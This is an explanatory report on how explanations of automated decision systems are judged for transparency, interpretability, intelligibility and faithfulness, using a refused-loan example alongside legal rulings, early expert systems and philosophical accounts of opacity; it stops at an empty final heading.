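# Intelligibility, interpretability and transparency as criteria for judging explanations of automated systems

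## Automated systems, explanations and how an explanation is judged

An automated decision system is a computer program that takes in data about a person or a case and produces a decision, or a score that somebody uses to make one. Banks use such systems to grant loans, and employers use them to sort applications. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises a dispute in which a mobile telephone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because a scoring company's program had rated the customer's credit standing as too low. The customer wanted to know why, and an Austrian court found that the scoring company had failed to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", which EU data protection law requires.

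The model is the part of such a system that turns data into a result. It can be a formula or a set of rules that people wrote. It can also come from machine learning, in which a procedure adjusts many quantities until the model's outputs fit a record of past cases. Each item of data that the model uses, such as an applicant's income or the number of links in an e-mail, is called a feature.

A black box is a system of which an observer can see or follow only the inputs and outputs. A system can be a black box because its owner keeps the model secret, or because the model is too complex to follow even when published. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review written for the American defence research agency DARPA, follows the computer scientist Ed Felten in treating confidentiality and complexity as separate problems. Publishing a model ends the secrecy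 but doesn't make a complex model easier to follow.

### A refused loan

Suppose that a lender's system uses three features and approves a loan at a score of 8 or more:

score = 3 × income in tens of thousands − 4 × missed payments + years in the job

Ana earns 30,000, has missed one payment and has two years in her job. Her score is 9 − 4 + 2 = 7, and the lender refuses her. Ana is the explainee, the person who receives the explanation, whether or not she operates the system (here she does not). The lender could give her any of these:

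- the whole formula, with her own values filled in;
- the statement "with one more year in your job you would have been approved";
- the statement "you were refused because you rent".

The statement about renting is false. The system has no feature for renting, and Ana would have scored 7 if she had owned her home.

Explanations differ in how much of a system they cover. A local explanation covers one decision, and a global explanation covers the system's behaviour as a whole. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), a checklist for describing explanation methods, adds an intermediate level, the cohort explanation, which holds for a subgroup of cases. The statement about one more year is local because it is true of Ana but false of an otherwise identical applicant with two missed payments. The formula is global, but it also explains Ana's case once the lender puts in her numbers.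 The lender can use one explanation in both ways when the model is small, but usually has to choose between a local and a global explanation when it is large.

A post-hoc explanation accounts for a model's output after the fact and need not show how the model produced it. Sokol and Flach contrast it with an ante-hoc explanation, where the model that makes the prediction also serves as the explanation, as the lender's formula does. If the lender instead used a learned model with thousands of features, its engineers could run many made-up applicants resembling Ana through the model, record the results, and fit a three-feature formula to them. Ana would receive a formula that looked exactly like the one above but only approximated the model.

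Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, point out that a local approximation of this sort may be accurate for the case being explained but arbitrarily bad for others. Whoever builds one has to trade off accuracy, simplicity and the range of cases it covers. They knew of no work on conveying those limits to lay people.

Wachter and colleagues proposed the counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in the input would have changed the output. Its general form is that the system returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned *p′* if they had had certain other values. Ideally the change is as small as possible. A lender can find such statements by running the system on altered data, without opening the model to the applicant. Much of the attraction for Wachter and colleagues was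 that this gives the applicant something to act on while protecting the lender's trade secrets. Several counterfactuals are usually true at once, as they are for Ana.

| Change to Ana's data | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three years in the job instead of two | 8 | Approved |
| Income of 34,000 instead of 30,000 | 8.2 | Approved |
| No missed payment instead of one | 11 | Approved |
| Owning a home instead of renting | 7 | Refused |

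Whether an extra year or an extra 4,000 of income is the "smallest" change depends on how you weigh years against money, which the lender's formula does not determine. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open and suggest offering several different counterfactuals. Which ones are offered matters to Ana, because she can wait a year but cannot undo a payment she really missed.

She could also read too much into the explanation. It describes the present model, which the lender may have replaced by next year. It also isn't evidence that staying in a job makes people better at repaying. Sokol and Flach specifically warn against inferring that something is a cause in the world because changing it would alter the system's output.

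### Three criteria, and faithfulness

Transparency here means how far a system's real workings can be inspected at a stated level. The formula with Ana's values makes the lender's model completely transparent at the level of the calculation, but not at the level above, where somebody decided that a missed payment should lower the score by four points rather than two. The statement about one more year shows Ana only that the system uses job length and that one year was enough to change the result, and the statement about renting shows her nothing about how the system works.

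Interpretability is how far a person can work out, from the model or from an explanation of it, what the model does with its inputs. The formula does well again, at least for someone at ease with arithmetic. Ana can calculate that one missed payment weighs as much as four years in a job, and that after a second missed payment she would need seven years in her job to pass. From the counterfactual she can work out only the result for her own case with a year added. She could not work out what a second missed payment would do, or even that missed payments count. From the statement about renting she can easily predict that buying a flat would get her the loan, but that prediction is wrong. An explanation that is easy to use is therefore not interpretable in this sense unless what a person works out from it matches what the model does.

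Intelligibility is how well a particular person, given her background and goal, comes to understand the system as she needs to, so we can't judge it here without knowing something about Ana. If she wants to know how to get a loan, the statement about one more year gives her the answer directly, whereas she would have to work it out from the formula (and if she overlooks "in tens of thousands", she will calculate her score as about 90,000). But suppose she never missed a payment and the lender's records are wrong. The formula with her values would show her the error and let her see that correcting it raises her score to 11. The statement about one more year, though true, would lead her to wait twelve months. Neither explanation is more intelligible in general. The statement about renting would not help her in either case, even if she felt she had understood.

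Unlike the other explanations, that statement lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation is true of how the system actually reached its output. The formula is faithful and complete, while the counterfactual is faithful but covers little of how the system works. Faithfulness concerns the system, not the subject matter it deals with. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a study of systems that handle images and text, adopts a definition by the researcher Camburu that separates an accurate description of the model's decision process from a correct argument about the task. Tenants may well default more often than owners, in which case the statement about renting would be a respectable argument about credit risk but still a false account of why this system refused Ana.

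It would also sound convincing, a property researchers call plausibility and distinguish from faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A developer adds a text generator to a model and trains it on human-written explanations. The generator learns to produce the sort of reason people give, but nothing in the training ties its sentences to what the model did. A lender that trained one on its loan officers' old letters could easily end up telling Ana about her rent. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. That seems right for Ana too, since a baffling letter might have made her ask again.

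### The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s

These difficulties predate machine learning. Expert systems were programs that gave specialist advice by applying rules, mostly of the form "if this, then that", which their builders had drawn from specialists. One of the best known was MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. Its designers wanted it to explain its advice. This looked easy because the rules were already in readable form, so the designers had the program print them.

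*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) reproduces a session in which the program asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. The physician types WHY three times, and each answer consists of rules and goals. The first gives the rule that needs the physician's reply, the second gives the rule that depends on the first, and the third gives the overall goal of finding the organism that causes the patient's meningitis.

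MYCIN's rules left out information needed to explain them. One rule barred the program from prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program could apply the rule without that information, so nobody had included it. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalled that he knew what every word of the rule meant but didn't understand why it was correct. When he used MYCIN's rules to build a tutoring program for medical students, he was surprised by how little the printed rules helped them.

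Adding the missing reasons is not enough, because there is no natural place to stop. Clancey notes that the chain of reasons behind the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. How much of that chain an explanation should include depends on what the listener already knows and why they want the explanation.

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes a related problem with a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The program explained itself by translating its code into English. For a patient with an underactive thyroid, it reported that it had added the condition to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added the condition to a list of reasons. Most of these steps were record-keeping, which a physician would find more confusing than helpful, and the program never plainly stated that it was about to lower the dose. The explanation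 was faithful and open, but it did not give the reader a clear account of what the program was doing.

Swartout had also listened to medical students and fellows as they tried the program in 1979. They asked how it had calculated a figure, why a step made medical sense, and what its own questions meant. One of them could not tell whether "stable" kidney function covered a patient whose kidneys were stable but abnormal. Translating the program's code into English could answer only the questions about method. Swartout therefore had another program write the advisor from a store of medical facts and principles and record how it did so. The system could then use this record to give reasons, such as that the dose is lowered when calcium is high because high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms. The trials were informal and Swartout did no formal analysis, so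 they show that such questions arise but not how often.

The alternative was to store ready-made sentences and display them at the right moment. Swartout objected that a programmer can change the code and forget to update the sentence. Ana's letter could be wrong for this reason if an earlier version of the lender's model used renting as a factor and nobody updated the text when the model changed.

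It is hard to tell how much poor explanations hurt these systems. According to Mueller and colleagues, physicians who ranked fifteen desirable abilities of a diagnostic program put explaining its decisions first and never making a wrong diagnosis fourteenth. But MYCIN's failure to catch on is weak evidence about explanations, because a consultation also took twenty minutes, staff had to type in all the data, and the wards had no terminals. Better evidence that restating rules was not enough comes from what Clancey and Swartout found when they examined the explanations themselves.

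By the end of the period, builders of these systems were listing separately the criteria for explanations that they had at first not distinguished. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, name nine requirements, including fidelity, their word for faithfulness, and sensitivity to the user's knowledge and goals.

### Several fields, several vocabularies

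Interest in explanation faded along with expert systems, in what Mueller and colleagues call an "Explainability Winter" of about two decades, and returned with machine learning. The *Introduction* to Molnar's textbook dates the boom to around 2015 and treats "interpretable machine learning" and "explainable AI" as two names for one field. Even the explanations that disappointed users in the 1980s are now difficult to produce, because MYCIN's builders had rules to restate and a model with millions of learned parameters has no such rules.

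People working on the problem also wanted different things from a solution. Machine learning researchers, as Wachter and colleagues describe them, mostly wanted tools for debugging models, while scholars of law and ethics wanted to see the logic of a decision so that they could test whether it was lawful or contest it. As a result, they used terms differently. Sokol and Flach write that most explanation methods are designed for transparency, by which they mean explaining some component of a system to its user. This is much looser than the working sense of the term.

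The Austrian case shows how much the verdict on an explanation can depend on what the criteria are taken to mean. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company might meet the requirements of transparency and intelligibility by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result, but that merely handing over an algorithm is not concise and intelligible enough. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the judgment, interprets it to mean that even a detailed step-by-step account is not sufficient. The Court's sense of "transparency" therefore favours the statement about one more year, which is barely transparent in the working sense. It is less clear how Ana's formula would fare, because it is an algorithm but a very short one. The statement about renting would fail because the Court requires a description of the procedure and principles "actually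 applied".

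## What transparency means

People use "transparency" to mean either disclosure, where the owner of a system releases information about it, or that somebody can follow how the system works. The Court of Justice separated these two meanings when it ruled that merely handing over an algorithm is not enough.

Disclosure and understanding can each occur without the other. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes eight sources of opacity, and only intentional concealment is a failure to disclose. Another is lost knowledge. Many businesses still depend on COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s, but its last generation of programmers is retiring, so a company can own every line of a program that nobody on its staff can read. Outsiders can also use reverse engineering to learn about workings that an owner keeps secret, as campaigners tried to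 do with the German credit-scoring system SCHUFA.

Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, call a system transparent only when somebody understands it. They argue that an organisation can share all its documentation, procedures and code and still not be transparent, if the relevant audience does not understand them. The working sense instead treats a particular person's understanding as a matter of intelligibility. Separating transparency from intelligibility is useful because a lender that hides its formula needs a different remedy from one that sends it to a customer who can't do the arithmetic. Mann and colleagues suggest checking for concealment first and then asking whether the relevant experts can follow the system. If experts can follow it but a layperson can't, the layperson lacks skills, knowledge or tools. If the experts can't follow it either, the problem has another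 cause, such as the system's complexity.

### The whole model, its parts and its training

Machine learning researchers often say that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, as the lender's formula does. A neural network passes the features through layers of small units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and transforms the result. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, tested this claim by asking what a person would have to grasp for a model to count as transparent, and found three levels:

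- Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. (The word here also covers predicting the output without doing the calculation.)
- Decomposability concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a weight is the number of points that a missed payment costs.
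- Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Somebody understands the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution even for new data.

A small neural network can be more simulatable than a large linear model or decision tree, which reverses the usual ranking. A decision tree sorts a case by a series of yes-or-no questions, and a full tree twenty questions deep has about a million end points. One prediction takes only twenty questions, but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for each prediction. A linear model with 10,000 features needs 10,000 multiplications for every prediction. A neural network with three inputs, two units in the middle and one output can have as few as eight weights, and a patient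 person could work through it in minutes. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable.

The small network may still do badly on decomposability, since its middle units need not correspond to anything a person has a word for. But linear models often match the accuracy of large networks only when their designers feed them heavily processed features, which makes their parts hard to explain too. Even the weight on a plain feature can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether it also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Without those features, vaccination partly stands in for being at risk if people at high risk get vaccinated more often. Lipton finds the usual ranking of linear models above deep networks uncontroversial only for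 algorithmic transparency, because there are proofs about training linear models that are lacking for deep networks.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

A model also has to run as a program, on a machine and on data, and each of these can be opaque. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* therefore distinguishes three forms of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn input into output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill, and asks what remains opaque to competent people with access to the system.

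Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, knew which model they wanted to compute but not exactly how their software computed it. They ran the same model through two standard packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. Strictly speaking, a program with errors does not run the intended algorithm, so their functional transparency was imperfect as well. Even correct code can be opaque, though, because programmers can write the same algorithm in many languages and organize the code in many ways.

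The reverse happens with neural networks. Someone who has the weights and an image can, at least in a small network, trace every unit's response through to the final classification, but may still not know what rule the network uses to tell one kind of image from another. Creel similarly objects to definitions of transparency, possibly including Lipton's, that only require a person to be able to step from one input to one output. Even in the most tangled program, an input that immediately produces an error message is easy to follow.

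Someone can know a system's algorithm and code without knowing what happened when it ran. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the computers of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data, and reading the program would not reveal this. Some courts use scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and these scores often count prior arrests. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, the scores will reflect that bias, and detecting it requires knowing how the arrest data were produced.

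One can also learn about a system's data and little else. Google researchers used an image-recognition network to generate pictures of what it treated as a dumbbell, and the pictures included forearms. The researchers suspected that every dumbbell in the training photographs had an arm holding it. They could tell from this what to change in the photographs, but not which units of the network to alter. Creel counts this as run transparency, which stretches "run" to include training.

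Creel's most debatable classification is of LIME, a tool that fits a small linear model to a large model's behaviour around one case, as the lender's engineers might do for Ana. To explain a diagnosis of flu, it might list sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue. Creel calls this a type of functional transparency while granting that the original system never builds such a linear model. Lipton classifies the same tool as post-hoc explanation. Lipton's classification fits the working sense of transparency better, because LIME describes a pattern in the outputs near one case without showing how the large model produces it.

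### Opaque to whom, and for what purpose

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity in 2009 as relative to a person and a time. A process is opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at t, and it is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, calls this the most frequently cited definition. On this definition, a COBOL program can become opaque to a company even if nobody changes its code, and the lender's formula can go from opaque to transparent for Ana once she learns all of its relevant elements.

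Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition does not specify which elements are relevant. If the elements of a climate simulation are large, such as the solution of its equations for a given moment, a scientist can know their outcomes, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition matters. The agent's interests cannot determine which elements are relevant either, since a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who did not care about it. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition allows comparisons between methods but no longer describes opacity to a particular agent such as Ana. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, goes further and argues that some opacity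 does not arise from agents' limitations at all.

The purposes of transparency matter even if they cannot define opacity. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) lists eight types of transparency, each with its own aim. Developers want to debug a system, users want to predict what it will do, and the wider public wants to know its strengths and limits. Someone in Ana's position wants to check and challenge one decision. A regulator may want a detailed trail to audit after an accident, and safety standards call for monitoring and testing. In the remaining two types, a company explains its system to keep users comfortable with it or to lead them to do something, such as buy a recommended product. The company benefits from these explanations, although they are addressed to the user. Even a faithful explanation can serve the company if the company chose it from many. For example, Ana's lender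 might prefer to mention her years in the job rather than a missed payment, which she would be more likely to dispute.

These aims can conflict. Weller discusses a Bulgarian law that requires much government software to be open source. A machine learning system consists of both code and data, so the code alone may reveal little about it. Also publishing the data could violate people's privacy, help others game the rules and remove the incentive to develop private software. A lender that published everything would help Ana contest her refusal, but it would also make her missed payment public.

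Accurate information can do harm even when nobody abuses it. Weller borrows an example in which six drivers, split between two routes, each have a delay of 83 units. They then learn of a link road between the routes. Each driver takes the quickest way for them, the shared stretches become congested, and everyone's delay rises to 92.

### Three hard cases

Lipton's levels and Creel's forms together give six questions to ask about a system. For the first two systems in the table, the person asking is assumed to be an expert.

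| What can the person know? | A published file of billions of weights | A climate model full of local patches | The lender's formula, handed to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every calculation behind an output, in reasonable time | No | No | Yes |
| The meaning of each part | Mostly no | Yes, except for the patches | Yes |
| How training produced the model | Not from the file | Not applicable to hand-written parts | Not from the formula |
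| Which algorithm turns input into output | No | In outline | Yes, if the program follows the formula |
| How the code carries it out | Each step, but not what the steps achieve together | In part | No |
| How it ran in one case | Only with further records | Only with further records | Only with the values the lender used |

Publishing a model's weights discloses a great deal, but almost nobody can use them to follow how the model reaches its results. If a network used each of ten billion weights once to produce a result, a person doing one multiplication a second would need more than 300 years to check it. Humphreys thought that such a process would become transparent if someone could slow it down enough for a human to examine each step. Creel replies that a check lasting longer than a human lifetime leaves the program opaque in practice. The person would also have checked only the arithmetic,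 and would not have learned why it produces a correct answer. Publishing the weights is still useful because experts can run tests on a published model that they could not run on a secret one.

Climate models can be hard to understand even for the people who wrote them. They join many smaller models, of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation, and programmers add kludges to make these work together. A kludge is a local fix with no basis in theory. It may be short and readable, but nobody can explain its effect in physical terms, for example by saying that it improves the treatment of clouds by modelling raindrops better. Enough of these fixes may change which algorithm the model actually runs. Lenhard and Winsberg, two philosophers whom Creel discusses, think that for some climate models no method can reveal how much each sub-model contributes to the whole model's successes and failures.

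Ana's formula passes tests that the other two systems fail, but she can't see whether the lender's program carries it out. Suppose the program drops fractions when it converts income into tens of thousands. An applicant like Ana who earns 34,000 would calculate a score of 8.2 and expect approval. The program would use 3 instead of 3.4, calculate a score of 7 and refuse the application.

### Whether trust requires transparency

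Creel gives two reasons for wanting transparency, besides the fact that scientists, programmers and citizens ask for it. The first is that it helps with scientific explanation. On mechanistic accounts, explaining something means identifying its parts and the causal relations among them, which inputs and outputs alone do not reveal. The second is that transparency helps people detect errors. Often there is no independent way to check a computation's output, so people have to examine the process. At the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, algorithms keep only 100 of the 600 million collisions that the detectors register each second. If a neural network wrongly discarded an important collision, the evidence of its mistake would be lost too.

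Humphreys argued in 2004 that where opacity cannot be removed, "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science" (quoted in Creel). He thought scientists should then improve their models by trial and error and treat the link between a model and its solutions as a black box. Creel replies that one form of transparency can serve a particular task even when the others are out of reach. The dumbbell pictures support her, but they don't show what to do when no useful form is attainable. Lipton adds that insisting on transparency could rule out models that match or surpass people at complex tasks, and that people themselves are not transparent at any of the three levels.

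In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) restates computational reliabilism, a positive case for trust without transparency. On this view, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it came from a reliable system, meaning one whose outputs are true or scientifically valid most of the time. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm. It includes technical performance (such as validation against data), the expertise and established theory that went into the system, and what other researchers conclude when they replicate and dispute the results. Durán compares this to trusting a microscope because of the laws of optics, the skill of its user and the standards of a scientific community. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people in general already take a reliabilist attitude to machine learning without stating it.

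Durán's example is a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. By Durán's account, it was right about 95% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 48% when Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels. Durán argues that it would be circular to justify believing a classification by pointing to the functions that produced it, and that the system is unreliable because it has no connection to what anyone knows about crime. This argument seems right, but it counts only against a narrow kind of transparency. Anyone seeking run transparency would ask where the two sets of photographs came from, and Durán concedes in a note that explanation methods might show that the network ignored everything relevant to criminality.

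A harder case for reliabilism is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. As Lipton recounts, it gave patients with asthma a lower risk, which was accurate because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed treatment, these patients would lose the care that had protected them. Validation on past patients would not expose the problem, because the pattern is in the data. Durán discusses the same model and treats physicians' doubts about it as part of the social assessment of reliability. But physicians can object only after somebody has noticed how asthma affects the model's predictions. They could find this out without inspecting the model, by comparing outputs for patients with and without asthma, but only if they thought to check asthma. Inspecting the model would show them which comparison to make.

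Durán accepts that indicators of reliability can conflict or lose their force, and that a system may be reliable only in some settings. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Humphreys worried about errors that are too rare to affect a success rate but serious when they happen, and Durán has proposed further conditions to prevent them. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt 2026) builds on the theory but argues that people who act on a result need their own reasons for thinking the system reliable. This typically requires institutions that divide the work of checking, and the assessment must consider the ethical stakes.

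Reliability can replace transparency for some of Weller's purposes but not for others. With a self-driving car, most people want few accidents, and Weller suggests it may make sense to accept much less transparency in return for far fewer deaths. A lender deciding whether to rely on its scores in general is in a similar position. But a system that is right about 95 applicants in 100 may still be wrong about Ana, and its success rate gives her no way to find a false record of a missed payment.

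### Seeing a system and governing it

In *Seeing without Knowing*, Ananny and Crawford doubt the transparency ideal for a different reason. As Kemper and Kolkman report the argument, transparency cannot be a characteristic of an algorithmic model, because people and algorithms produce it together in a particular setting. Kemper and Kolkman conclude that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, meaning people interested enough to examine it. Ana could understand the formula perfectly and think that four points for a missed payment is excessive, but have no means of changing it. She would need a court or regulator willing to look at the formula and able to act on what it found.

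This is a good argument against treating disclosure as sufficient, but the claim that transparency cannot belong to the model is stronger than it needs to be. A critical audience can do much less if the lender keeps the formula secret, and publishing it changes what people can inspect, even if nobody has read it yet. Ananny and Crawford themselves call for treating the limits of transparency as "openings". *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems* (2023) takes up that call by proposing accounts of public-sector systems that different groups would find relevant and useful. For Ana, such an account might include the formula, the values the lender used, and the name of somebody with the authority to correct them.

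## What interpretability means

Ana may not be able to work out what the lender's model does, even with the formula, her own values and the name of somebody who can correct them. The working sense of interpretability covers the ability to work this out, but researchers also define the word in other ways. The survey *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) lists several definitions. Miller and colleagues define interpretability as the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision, and Kim and colleagues define it as the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's decisions.

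A person can have either of these abilities without the other. A broker who has watched the lender for years might predict nearly every result by sensing which applicants look reliable, without knowing that the model counts missed payments. Ana could learn that the lender refused her the loan because of her missed payment and still not be able to predict anyone else's result. The working sense is closer to Kim and colleagues' definition, but it excludes the broker, whose predictions don't come from the model or from an explanation of it.

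Researchers also disagree about what kind of thing interpretability is. Some treat it as a property of models, some as something people do to explanations, some as a link between an output and a decision, and some as a hidden property that can only be inferred from what users do.

### Understandable terms

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) draws on a dictionary to define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human or to present it "in understandable terms". By this definition, interpretability is a property of a model or of the way someone presents it.

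Doshi-Velez and Kim want interpretability because of what they call incompleteness, which means that people often can't write down everything they want from a system. A lender can measure how accurately its model predicts defaults, but it can't list every way the model might be unfair. Even if the lender explicitly protects certain groups, the model may have picked up a bias that nobody anticipated. Someone who can follow the model's reasons has a chance of noticing it. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, because engineers who are unsure of a missile's position can calculate how unsure they are. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for interpretability when nothing important is missing from the specification. Machines that sort mail by postal code and systems that keep aircraft from colliding both work without giving explanations. In such cases, either mistakes have no serious consequences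 or engineers have studied the problem so well that people trust the results.

The definition is weak because it leaves "explain" and "understandable" undefined. Doshi-Velez and Kim admit that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive" and complain that most research relies on "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers declare a type of model interpretable and then look for the best model of that type, which doesn't help anyone compare different types. Suppose one lender scores applicants on three features and another compares each applicant with five typical past borrowers. Both models are small, but their sizes can't be compared directly because one is measured in features and the other in borrowers.

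The statement that Ana was refused because she rents is a harder case. Its terms are very easy to understand, and Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition does not explicitly require it to be true of the model. One of the tests they propose is stricter than their definition. Ana would have to use the statement to predict the model's output, and her wrong prediction would show that the statement is false of the model.

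### Turning one explanation into another

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, treat interpretation as something that people do to an explanation. They argue that neural networks are already explainable. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue and agreed with experts 90% of the time when a hospital used it. To explain why it classified one image as dense, somebody can list the numbers that encode the image, the network's structure and all its weights, add the rule that the network chooses the most probable category, and deduce the result. Philosophers of science have recognised deductions from facts and laws as explanations since the 1940s. Erasmus and colleagues argue that three other standard accounts of explanation, which rely on statistics, causes and mechanisms, fit neural networks equally well.

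Erasmus and colleagues argue that the whole list of weights is an explanation, even though nobody could take it in. We can explain why a steel bearing moved across a table by saying that magnets attract such metals and that someone brought a magnet close. Adding the distance, the friction and the detailed laws of magnetism makes the explanation harder to follow but no less of an explanation. How well someone understands it depends on the person as well as the explanation. On this account, interpreting means turning an explanation into a more understandable one.

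They classify interpretations by three pairs of terms, which the lender's formula can illustrate.

An explanation has premises, a conclusion and a way of getting from one to the other. An interpretation is total if it changes all three and partial if it changes only some of them. Suppose the lender's records contain only "s = 3a − 4b + c, with a = 3, b = 1 and c = 2, so s is below 8". Replacing every letter with its meaning, so that the conclusion becomes "Ana's credit score is too low", is a total interpretation. For a partial interpretation, the lender might keep the conclusion that Ana's score is too low but reach it from new premises, for instance that a missed payment cancels out four years in a job and that Ana is one year short.

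An interpretation can also be local or global, which Erasmus and colleagues treat as a comparison. One explanation is local relative to another if it explains only a part of what the other explains. For applicants who have never missed a payment, the lender's formula shrinks to:

score = 3 × income in tens of thousands + years in the job

This is local relative to the full formula, but it covers far more than an explanation of one refusal. It is perfectly accurate within its range, just as the absolute value of *x* is *x* when *x* is positive.

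The last pair is approximate and exact (Erasmus and colleagues say "isomorphic"). An approximate interpretation replaces the model *f* with a more understandable function *g* whose outputs are close to it, for example by keeping the squared difference (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² small when summed over all inputs. If most applicants have been in their jobs for about three years, the lender could give everyone three points for it:

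approximate score = 3 × income in tens of thousands − 4 × missed payments + 3

This is close for most people, but it gives Ana 8 points and so wrongly shows that she passed. An exact interpretation puts the same model into another form. The lender could tell applicants how long they need to have been in their jobs:

years needed = 8 − 3 × income in tens of thousands + 4 × missed payments

Ana needs 8 − 9 + 4 = 3 years and has 2. The rule always gives the same loan decisions as the formula, and it shows Ana directly what she lacks.

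Neither method guarantees understanding. Erasmus and colleagues point out that a person can understand one model but not an equivalent one, just as they can understand an English sentence but not its translation. Engineers can train a decision tree to copy a network's outputs as closely as they like, but for useful networks the tree tends to become very large. Limiting its size makes the copy less accurate.

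Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, call the distinction between explaining and interpreting "rather stipulative". If explaining a network were as easy as listing its weights, computer scientists would not be working so hard to do it. They also usually want to understand the model, not to simplify an explanation they already have. The objection is strongest for secret systems. The campaigners who tried to reverse-engineer SCHUFA's credit scores had no list of weights to start from. If they had succeeded, they would have made the system more interpretable without simplifying any explanation they knew. Erasmus and colleagues could answer that the first explanation still existed in the company's files. That answer saves the definition but no longer describes what the campaigners were doing.

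### What an output means for a decision

In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Broniatowski (2021) distinguishes explanation from interpretation. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals and values. When a car's check-engine light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's program detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

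In a medical example, a system estimates a 5–10% probability that a patient's respiratory infection is bacterial, and recommends no antibiotics. An explanation would list the symptoms, the weight of each and the sum. An interpretation for the physician would be that antibiotics are almost certain not to help and could have uncomfortable side effects, and that unnecessary use could harm other people by promoting resistance.

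The distinction draws on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people store the same information in several forms at once, from exact figures to the gist. When making decisions, they prefer the least precise form that still makes a useful distinction. Extracting the gist requires background knowledge. Suppose a program that sorts online accounts into malicious and harmless ones is right 26.7% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. A novice might rank it below a program that is right 52.4% of the time. A computer scientist would notice that reversing the first program's answers would make them right 73.3% of the time, while the second program is barely better than tossing a coin.

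Broniatowski also describes a loan system as a series of levels, from the hardware at the bottom through the computation, the neural network and the credit score to the loan recommendation at the top. A person moves down the levels to learn how the system does something, and up to learn why. The formula with Ana's values shows how the lender arrived at 7. To explain why a missed payment should count at all, somebody has to move up and tell her that the lender is trying to predict who will repay. Broniatowski concludes that, at least for end users without training in data science, a system that helps them make meaningful decisions may be less explainable, and vice versa.

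In this report's working terms, Broniatowski's "explainability" is closer to transparency and interpretability, and his "interpretability" is closer to intelligibility. NIST's draft taxonomy of AI risks (2021) makes much the same distinction, but its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists "explainable and interpretable" as one characteristic of trustworthy systems.

On this account, an interpretation can be good and still conceal a broken mechanism. Suppose a programming error makes the medical system ignore fever, and so it recommends no antibiotics for a patient who needs them. The physician would receive the same advice about benefits, side effects and resistance, with nothing to indicate the error. Interpretation alone would not satisfy the American credit rules that Broniatowski quotes, which require a lender to "accurately describe the factors actually considered". To do that,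 the lender has to consult the mechanism.

### A property that shows only in behaviour

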